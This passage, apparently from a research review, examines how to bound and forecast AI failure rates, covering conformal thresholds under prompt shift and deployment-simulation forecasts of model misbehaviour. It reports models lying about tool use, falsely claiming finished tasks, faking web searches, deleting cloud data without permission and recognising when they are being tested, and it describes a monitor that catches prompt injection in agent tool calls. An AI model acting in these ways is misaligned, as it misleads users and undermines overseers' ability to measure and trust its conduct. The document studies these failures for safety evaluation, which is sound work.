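No formula can recover the failure rate if the grader never flags the failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test rounds, though human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. With a flagged rate of zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or less, however many failures there are. The gate's design was partly at fault. In a later set of 220 rounds, the model grader noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. This was one company's small study of mostly commercial defects, but a safety team could also fail to connect its grader's findings to its gate.

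Checking every flagged conversation gives the developer real failures to study and fix, but it does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose reviewers examine all 1,090 flagged deployment conversations and confirm 90 failures, then examine 300 random unflagged ones and find none. Up to 0.99% of the unflagged conversations could still be failures, so the upper bound for all 100,000 conversations is about 1.07%.

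### What a reported bound must state

The figures from this one case range from 0.135% to 4.4%, and a reader can't interpret any of them without knowing what it assumes.

| Method | Result | Kind of result | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw red-team rate | 4.4% | Estimate for the test prompts | Says nothing about deployment |
| Reweighting | 0.135% | Estimate | Group failure rates carry over, and the deployment shares are right |
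| Three group bounds combined | 2.07% | 95% bound | As for reweighting, and prompts within each group are independent |
| 300 deployment conversations | 0.99% | 95% bound | The sample is random, and later use resembles the beta test |
| Red-team and deployment data pooled | 0.88% | 95% bound | All the conditions for the two bounds above |
| RECaST | 0.37% to 0.64% | Prediction | The model and the prior are right |
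| Model grader on 100,000 conversations | 0.53% | Approximate 95% bound | The grader's error rates are the same as on red-team prompts |

Every row also assumes correct human grades for all the cases it uses, except the last, which assumes them only for the red-team set.

The report should also define the failure rate. Kaur points out that an observed harm rate depends on the model but also on the method of eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling procedure. The developer should therefore name the version of the system, its tools and instructions, the grading standard, and the period the deployment data cover. She should also say whether the rate is per response or per conversation.

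In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator fix the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before testing begins. That would prevent a developer from choosing the tolerance to suit the result. The developer should also choose the method for computing the bound in advance. The table contains four 95% bounds, and if she computes them all and reports the lowest, the chance that it is too low could be as high as 20%. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that a developer who compares several graders on the human-graded sample needs separate data to estimate the chosen grader's error rates, or a correction for having used the same data to choose it.

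## Do calibrated thresholds for language models hold when the prompts change?

The bounds so far apply to a system whose behaviour is fixed, but a developer can also have the system abstain when it is likely to be wrong. She can set the threshold for abstaining by conformal risk control, as for the monitor that flags steps in transcripts. Each prompt gets an uncertainty score, such as the negative log-probability of the system's answer, and the system answers only if the score is at or below the threshold. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention, so raising the threshold never reduces the total loss. The developer picks the highest threshold at which (W + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, where W is the number of wrong answers the system gives on n calibration prompts. This keeps the expected loss on a new prompt at or below α if new prompts are exchangeable with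 the calibration prompts.

This limits the share of all prompts that get a wrong answer. With a target of 10%, a system that answers only 30% of prompts could still get a third of its answers wrong. Several of the studies below therefore limit the error rate among answers instead. Raising the threshold can raise or lower that rate, so the researchers compute an upper confidence bound on the rate at each candidate threshold and choose a loose threshold whose bound is below α. For a 10% target at 95% confidence, the exact binomial bound requires at least 29 answered calibration prompts, even if every answer is right.

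### The same questions in a new template

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from standardised tests. They set a threshold for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a target error rate of 10% among the answers it gave. They then changed only the template around the questions.

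| Template | Error among answers, old threshold | Error after recalibration | Share answered, old threshold | Share answered after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 6.7% | 67.4% | 36.0% |

Formal wording made almost no difference, but the reasoning template produced twice the permitted error. Recalibrating on prompts in that template fixed this but also reduced the number of right answers. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 14 to about two, and right answers fell from about 54 to about 34.

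Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's greater uncertainty under the reasoning template, but that can't fully explain it. Greater uncertainty can only remove answers, yet the number of wrong answers per 100 questions rose from about six to 14. The model must have got more questions wrong or been more confident in its mistakes. Reweighting by question would not have helped, because the questions were the same.

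The mix of questions matters too. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen's error averaged 9.9%, just under the 10% target, but it exceeded the target in 47% of 500 random splits of the data, compared with 11% without the shift. Even 11% is above the 5% one might expect, but some of the excess may come from the test itself, since an unusually easy calibration half leaves a hard test half. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shift raised the share of splits above the target from 9% to 32%. Salem and colleagues had sorted the questions by the model's own uncertainty, which might have caused the problem artificially, but it remained when they used another model's scores.

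Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty kept error below 10% in every split for both models. If a guarantee holds within each group, it also holds for any new mix of those groups, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends this reasoning to a class of covariate shifts that the developer chooses in advance. The drawback is again more abstention. Even without a shift, Salem and colleagues' full method, which also corrects for testing several groups at once, reduced the share of questions that Qwen answered from 84.9% to 47.8%.

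Milder changes may do less damage. *COFT* (2026), which presents a method for reducing bias in a model's reasoning, reports results for LLaMA-2-13B at a nominal coverage of 90%. Observed coverage was 91% on prompts like the calibration set, 88% after a change of style and 87% after a change of topic. *COFT* estimates that no prompt became more than 1.4 times as common after the change of topic, which would limit misses to 14%. But then even the best classifier could tell the two sets of prompts apart only about 64% of the time. That is hard to believe for prompts on different topics, so the observed miss rate of 13% may agree with the bound by luck.

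### When only abstention can meet the target

No threshold makes a weak model accurate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much abstention a target forces. Let μ be the error rate if the system answered everything, and p the share of prompts it does answer. If it meets the target, wrong answers make up at most αp of all prompts. The prompts it skips make up 1 − p, and at worst it would have got all of them wrong. Therefore

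μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With a base error μ of 40% and a target α of 10%, the system must abstain on at least a third of prompts. It would get 40 of 100 prompts wrong, and skipping 33 of those leaves 67 answers with seven errors. This assumes a perfect score that removes only wrong answers, while a real one also removes right answers. If μ is at or below α, the system can answer everything. Five of Kotte's models averaged 80.4% error on NQ Open, a set of factual questions, so the minimum abstention there at a 10% target is 78.2%.

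Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them unchanged on another. Some transfers kept the task of extracting names from text but changed the collection of texts, and others went from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to NQ Open. Base error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%. The thresholds missed the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs.

The change of dataset may not be the only cause of these failures. Average base error was 36% and 44% on the two source datasets, and Kotte could certify almost no threshold at the 10% level on tasks this hard, even without a shift. The runs do show that a threshold carried over from another dataset will not by itself make the model abstain enough when the model can't meet the error limit on the new task without abstaining.

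A transferred threshold can also be too strict. When Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, to ARC Challenge, Llama answered only 28.8% of questions, compared with 69.5% using a threshold calibrated on ARC itself. Qwen and a small Gemma model answered none with the transferred thresholds. Graded ARC questions fixed this for Llama, though 25 were too few to certify any threshold. With 100, Llama answered 55.9% of questions, and with 500 it answered 70.4%.

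### Reweighting towards the new prompts

A developer with ungraded prompts from the target population can give more weight to the calibration prompts that resemble them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, using MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For each of 16 open-weight models, they calibrated 90% sets of answer options on one subject and tested them on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell below 90%.

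Lin and colleagues turn each question into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier on these numbers to estimate importance weights. They replace each new question's weight with the largest weight of any calibration question, which avoids sets that contain every option and gives all new questions the same threshold. Median coverage rose for every model, and it rose most where the coverage of ordinary sets was furthest below its target. The sets grew only modestly.

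Like the doubly robust method, this method no longer flags individual unfamiliar questions, but it still produces larger sets when the target as a whole is unfamiliar. At 90% coverage, every set contains all the options if the effective sample size is below 9, and this cannot happen if it is above 81. Between 9 and 81, it depends on how uneven the weights are. The method's lower bound on coverage extends that of Barber and colleagues. The developer can't compute this bound without graded target cases.

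Other methods remove doubtful claims from an answer instead of withholding the whole answer, but their thresholds have the same weakness. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compares filters calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 with filters calibrated on claims from the tested model, Qwen3-4B. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and two other models behaved differently. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates a filter on easy medical questions and tests it on hard ones. It reports that reweighting brought coverage closer to the target in groups with different risks of false claims, while the filter kept a similar share of claims. The conditions favoured reweighting, though, because the researchers created the shift with a score based on the model's self-consistency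 and then estimated the weights from summaries of the same kind of score.

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights continually as prompts arrive, without needing to know which answers were false. Hu and colleagues prove that the average rate at which responses still contain a false claim approaches the target as prompts and calibration cases accumulate. The proof assumes covariate shift, with the response counted as part of the input. That assumption is more plausible here than usual, since the truth of a claim rarely depends on who asked for it. But the method estimates weights from a numerical summary of the text, and two responses with the same summary can differ in accuracy. Hu and colleagues report that it kept to the target better than methods that assume exchangeability on two existing benchmarks and on WildChat+, a new one built from real users' prompts.

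### What an honest certificate costs

A system can meet almost any error limit by answering very few questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore also require the system to answer at least 60% of target questions. Their method either certifies a threshold, with 95% confidence that both requirements hold, or refuses. They calibrated it on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and applied it to NewsQA, a set of similar questions about news articles, with an error limit of 10% among answered questions.

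The method refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 each with Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A simpler "plug-in" rule without the guarantee reported success in 99.9% of the Llama runs, and on average 27.8% of the answers in those runs were wrong. With DeepSeek it reported success only once, and 21.9% of the answers in that run were wrong. Liu and colleagues later estimated from the graded NewsQA answers that, at 10% error, Llama could have answered about 5% of questions and DeepSeek about 21%, so refusing was correct.

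But the method almost never issues a certificate, so it is hard to say in advance what the lack of one would mean. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued certificates in eight, while a version given the true importance weights issued them in 583. Neither issued a false certificate. In one setting, the version with known weights certified every time with 16,384 cases, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. Some of that 64-fold difference comes from other details of the two versions, but a developer who has to estimate weights from prompts should expect to need many more cases to get a real guarantee.

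### Updating the threshold after each outcome

A developer who learns the outcome after every prompt can adjust the threshold as she goes. Let αₜ be the miss rate that the method currently aims for, and let errₜ be 1 if the latest outcome exceeded its threshold and 0 otherwise. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With a target α of 10% and a step size γ of 0.02, each violation lowers the level by 1.8 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.2. The level holds steady only if one outcome in ten is a violation. It also cannot drift far, because below zero the threshold becomes infinite and violations stop, while above one every outcome is a violation. Over any sequence of T prompts, however they change, the violation rate must therefore be within (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(Tγ) of the target, which is 1.15 percentage points for 4,000 prompts.

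Opoku and Banahene (2026) point out in *PromptShift-CRC* that this result holds however one weights the past prompts, so weighting can help only in the short run, for example just after the prompts change. They tested this with 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, arranged in blocks that each came from a more or less toxic quarter of the dataset. GPT-2, a small, old model, continued each prompt, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuation. The threshold was a predicted upper limit on that score.

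In the 150 prompts after each change of block, a frozen threshold had a violation rate of 14.4%. Recalibrating on a moving window of recent prompts reduced this to 11.4%, and the full method, with online updates and similarity weights, reduced it to 9.5%. But online updates with an unweighted window did about as well, at 9.5% or 10.0% depending on the window's length. When Opoku and Banahene compared methods at equally strict thresholds, the weights lowered the violation rate by only 0.1 percentage points, about the size of the standard error. A second text generator and toxicity classifier gave similar results. The weights did remove the need to choose a window length, which is useful because the best length varied between datasets.

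On MMLU, even the frozen threshold had a violation rate of only 9.7% after the subject category changed. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, made such severe errors in every category that the upper limit on its risk score was always close to the maximum. Abstaining whenever the limit exceeded 0.5 would have blocked at least 99.9% of the questions.

Kotte's experiments with online updating gave mixed results. When the data changed gradually, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 runs and an updated one in only one. On the 16 transfers between datasets, updating missed it in 14 runs at every step size tried. One reason is that the rule controls wrong answers as a share of all prompts, so frequent abstention can hide a high error rate among the answers given. The rule may also contain a mistake. As printed, it lowers the confidence required for an answer after too many errors, which would allow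 more wrong answers. If the code does the same, these 14 failures are weak evidence against online updating.

A stricter monitor, which answers only when accumulated evidence supports a threshold, stayed within the target in all 16 transfers. On other, feasible tasks it answered 65% to 97% of prompts. But it needs the correct outcome even for prompts it did not answer. Kotte proves that feedback on answered prompts alone cannot support such a guarantee under arbitrary shifts, because the next shift might make every answer wrong, and this would be detectable only if the system answered. Chatbot developers seldom have a reliable grade for every conversation, let alone for answers the system never gave.

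### From wrong answers to unsafe actions

Most of these experiments concern factual errors or task accuracy. The toxicity test is closer to safety, but a continuation can exceed its limit without being toxic. In the least toxic quarter of prompts, 90% of continuations scored at most 0.004, so a harmless continuation with a score of 0.01 could count as a violation. Because only 4.1% of all continuations scored above 0.5, sets with 90% coverage could again miss every seriously toxic one.

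*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies a more direct safety failure, in which malicious text in an email or web page changes what an AI agent does with its tools. The paper's monitor scores each part of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment or the body of a message, for signs that untrusted content influenced it. Each type of part has its own threshold, because a single threshold for whole calls can miss a few dangerous parts among many harmless ones.

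The thresholds were frozen and then tested on eight combinations of attacks and models that were not used in calibration. The limit was that at most 2% of the most sensitive parts could be both corrupted and let through. The separate thresholds met this limit in all eight combinations, while a single conformal threshold met it in 57.5% of cases on average. The separate thresholds also met it in all 24 tests with unfamiliar sets of tools, where the worst rate was 1.5%. Conformal calibration was not the main reason for this robustness, since separate thresholds set without it did equally well on the eight combinations, though they met the limit in only 19 of the 24 tool tests.

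The protection reduced the share of tasks that agents completed in recorded runs, from 35.1% without a defence to 25.2% when the monitor restored trusted values in suspicious calls and 9.9% when it rejected those calls. Thresholds also failed when attacks left fewer traces for the detector. One frozen threshold, modelled on an earlier defence, let through 4.8% of them on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate thresholds brought the rate below 0.1%, but the monitor then blocked or changed 84% of harmless parts.

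Attacks were also far more common in these tests than they would be in ordinary use, affecting roughly 85% to 94% of the sensitive parts. The 2% limit would guarantee much less where attacks are rare. Rahman and colleagues describe a version calibrated only on attacked parts, whose guarantee does not depend on how common attacks are.

The failures on factual questions are relevant to safety because a new prompt template or dataset can change how often a given score goes with any kind of bad outcome, not only a wrong answer. A developer who changes the system's instructions should therefore recheck a safety threshold, even if the users' requests stay the same.

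The successes on factual questions carry over less well to safety. A model's uncertainty is some guide to whether its answer is wrong, but a model can be entirely confident while it helps with a harmful request, so a safety threshold needs a score that detects harm. Most of the factual studies also allow 10% error, which a system that fails in 0.1% of cases meets without ever abstaining. Certifying 0.1% error among answers takes at least 2,995 calibration answers with no errors, compared with 29 for 10%, and each change of template or product may require a new set.

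## How well have pre-release estimates predicted failure rates after release?

The main evidence comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways in ChatGPT, then measured the rates after release. About half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate, but one was 21 times too low.

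### Old conversations, new answers

Deployment simulation tests a candidate model on recent conversations that users had with the current model. The researchers pick user messages at random from these conversations and delete everything after each one. The candidate model writes the next answer, and an automated grader checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers flagged is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations for comparison. The simulation covers only one answer per conversation because longer simulations did not meaningfully improve the estimates in early experiments.

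The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task, but they also include remarks in the model's reasoning that it is being tested.

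The target population includes only GPT-5.4 conversations with people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic through the API or the coding agent Codex. The results therefore provide little evidence about software built on the model, where an operator writes the instructions and the model may have other tools.

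The forecasts also predict how often the grader flags answers, which can differ from how often the model fails. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, makes the same kinds of mistakes before and after release, so a forecast can look accurate even when both flag rates are wrong. If it flagged two harmless answers in every 100,000 as extremism, these would account for over 40% of GPT-5.4's measured extremism rate. OpenAI has since said that its grader for fabricated facts, the most common category, is known to have lower precision.

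### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table gives seven of the 20 categories, including those with the best and worst forecasts. Rates are per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
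| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2 and the simulation predicted almost all of the increase. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large.

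A much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model, did about as well as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give this naive forecast a median error of a factor of 1.53, compared with 1.47 for the simulation. The naive forecast's worst error was a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the simulation, but the simulation had more forecasts within a factor of two (15 compared with 13).

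Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive forecast.

The preregistered test was whether simulation would beat the naive forecast on a score based on the probability each gave to the observed counts. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Without the fabricated-facts category, its average would have been better than the naive forecast's. Simulation's advantage was in the categories that changed most. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

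The way the forecasts were registered affects how much weight to give these results. The researchers registered their first forecasts in early March 2026, before the release. In April, after the release but before the team had looked at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. The study therefore calls them "outcome-blinded", which is more careful than OpenAI's summary, which calls them "pre-registered". After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made simulation look worse. One error was that the registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The team published the results at all three stages, and simulation did not significantly beat the naive forecast at any of them.

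### The direction of change

A developer may care less about the exact rate of a behaviour than about whether it will become more or less common. The baseline for predicting this is OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a benchmark of real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

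Three of the benchmark's six misses were for extremism. No model failed on any of its extremism prompts, so the benchmark predicted no change each time, and the study counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, simulation was right on nine of ten predictions and the benchmark on seven. The ties are a weakness of a benchmark that has become too easy. But they also mean that the gap between 92% for simulation and 54% for the benchmark overstates how much better simulation predicts.

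The developer also can't know before release which changes will be large. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the benchmark was right nine times. Over all 27 changes, simulation was right 74% of the time and the benchmark 59%. Across all 20 categories, including those the benchmark doesn't cover, simulation was right for 84% of the large changes.

### Difficult prompts and ordinary ones

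Challenging Prompts is a benchmark built from prompts that earlier models failed, and its raw failure rates are very different from those in deployment. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, but only 0.063% of its answers to users were harassment, so the benchmark rate was over 300 times the deployment rate. Across the seven categories where it failed on any benchmark prompts, the benchmark rate was about 60 to 1,200 times the deployment rate. In the other two categories, it passed every benchmark prompt but still failed in deployment.

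Williams and colleagues tried to correct for the difference between benchmark and deployment rates by fitting a line relating the two, on logarithmic scales, for the three earlier models. They fitted each category separately. This method works badly when the benchmark rate falls to zero. GPT-5.4's benchmark rate for non-violent wrongdoing was zero, and the line forecast a deployment rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the measured rate was 11.4. Simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories. The registered test gives p = 0.047 after the corrections, but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

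Public attack benchmarks also differ from ordinary use in wording and meaning. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the queries. On a measure based on meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the queries (0.014 to 0.020), so passing both does not test a model on opposite sides of the deployment population.

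These numbers can't be used in the earlier bounds, because similar wording doesn't imply similar failure rates. They also don't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because a well-designed attack benchmark should be far from ordinary queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether the benchmarks resemble them, and would rather someone build one than enlarge the existing benchmarks.

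### Which shift caused the errors

After the release, the researchers could run one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. This separates two sources of error:

measured rate ÷ forecast = (measured rate ÷ rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations ÷ forecast).

The first factor compares simulated answers with answers from the real product, for the same model and population of conversations, so any difference is conditional shift. The second factor compares GPT-5.4's simulated answers to GPT-5.4 users with its simulated answers to GPT-5.2 users. Only the mix of conversations differs, so this factor measures the effect of covariate shift.

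The conditional shift caused larger errors than the change in conversations. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Reweighting the old conversations to resemble the new ones therefore could not have corrected the worst forecasts. The two errors can also partly cancel, so a good forecast may be partly due to luck. For example, if the simulation makes a rate three times too low and the old conversations make it 50% too high, the final forecast is half the true rate.

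Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves users, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because the same web search returns different results a month later. Before releasing a new model, the developer can measure this kind of error by simulating the current model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with its known failure rates. But the new model may use tools that the current one doesn't, so its error may be different.

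Covariate shift was small here partly because the four releases were so similar. All were chat models in the same product, released over about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence of robustness when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of that. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

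### Point forecasts with a short track record

These are point forecasts, not upper bounds. The measured rate for GPT-5.4 was above the forecast in 12 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, so a developer who had promised to stay below the forecasts would have broken that promise in most categories.

A binomial confidence bound on the simulated failures would not fix this, because it allows for sampling error but not for the two shifts. The developer could instead use the ratio of measured rate to forecast in each of the 20 past categories as a conformal score. If a 21st category were exchangeable with these, its measured rate would be at most 3.5 times its forecast with 90% probability, and at most 21 times with 95% probability. The 95% bound is much higher because it equals the largest of the 20 ratios, which is the one for calculator hacking.

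Even these factors apply only to another category in the same release. A bound for the next release depends on how many releases have been checked, because all the forecasts for one release come from the same simulation and share its faults. The study compares forecasts with outcomes for three releases, two of them in retrospect. Even if the next release is exchangeable with those three, the worst error so far bounds the next release's error with only 75% probability. A 95% bound would again take 19 releases.

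The study gives a confidence level for one statement, which is about entirely new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 0.0029% of them would appear 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. Suppose the audit always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new behaviours to find. The chance of missing any that are at least this common is then at most 5%, which gives 95% confidence that no new behaviour occurs in more than 0.0029% of conversations.

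It is much less certain whether the audit is that sensitive. The only evidence is one retrospective success, in which running the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before the model's release. This is encouraging because the behaviour was new and nobody had written a test for it. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and a rare or well-hidden behaviour would be harder to find.

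OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could measure failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues did with risky answers. Oversampling would still miss failures that depend on something no past user could have asked for.

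### Later releases

OpenAI published forecasts for its next model, GPT-5.5, in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) when it released the model in April 2026. It called the method experimental and said the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare these forecasts with what happened, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The comparison should have been the first clean test, because the forecasts were published before the outcomes were known.

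In April, OpenAI forecast that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 answers would violate its harassment policy. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the next generation, but reported no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in how the rate was measured. A developer can build a track record for its forecasts only if it keeps running the old simulation and grader alongside the new ones until the failure rates after release are known.

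The newer simulation seems better. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Sampling noise could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now also compares simulations of two models with each other, rather than with measured rates, so that a fault common to both cancels out. Using this method, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% of answers with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one category in ten would show a "significant" change by chance.

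OpenAI has also applied the method to its employees' use of coding agents, where a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second language model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model a real and a simulated session and asked it to judge which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Williams and colleagues had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so the simulator may have become good at fooling that judge. With newer models, the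 figure was about 42%.

This simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it then monitored real internal use and found an increase of similar size. This is a second correct prediction of the direction of change, though the users were OpenAI employees.

### How often the models noticed

A simulation built from real conversations looked less like a test to GPT-5.2 than conventional evaluations did. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to classify each session as a test or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones (according to OpenAI's summary) and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluation sessions. GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8%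 of sessions in two groups of alignment evaluations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

The gap was wider in a later simulation of coding agents, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced those sessions, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. A broader measure, counting any reasoning about grading or monitoring, was almost identical in simulated and real sessions.

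Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown signs of recognising that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. If tasks are independent, the upper bound on Astra's flagged rate is 0.083%, but this applies only to the simulated tasks.

### What an outside evaluator can achieve

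The forecasts above depend on conversations that only OpenAI holds, and OpenAI ran all of these checks itself. An outsider could use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each of 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates at which these answers were flagged with the rates in real use.

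Failure rates estimated from WildChat simulations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations from recent private conversations. This is surprisingly good for chats that were two to three years old. But picking the model that would misbehave less in a given category, out of two, using the WildChat simulations was right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

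*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. It reports that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside evaluator could use this as a rough margin of error, so a predicted rate of 10 in 100,000 might mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. Old chats could still reveal a new fault, as GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in deployment. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a behaviour needs a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

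Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether the model was being dishonest. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error in the estimated rates of misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Most of the increase came from a few categories, including concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. The test was still easier than an outsider's task would be, because OpenAI used its own graders and the same safety software as in its product.

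The predictions were much worse for behaviour that involves tools or longer tasks. In the six categories most closely tied to such work, the errors were on average about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of only a greeting, so they have little in common with an agent's work.

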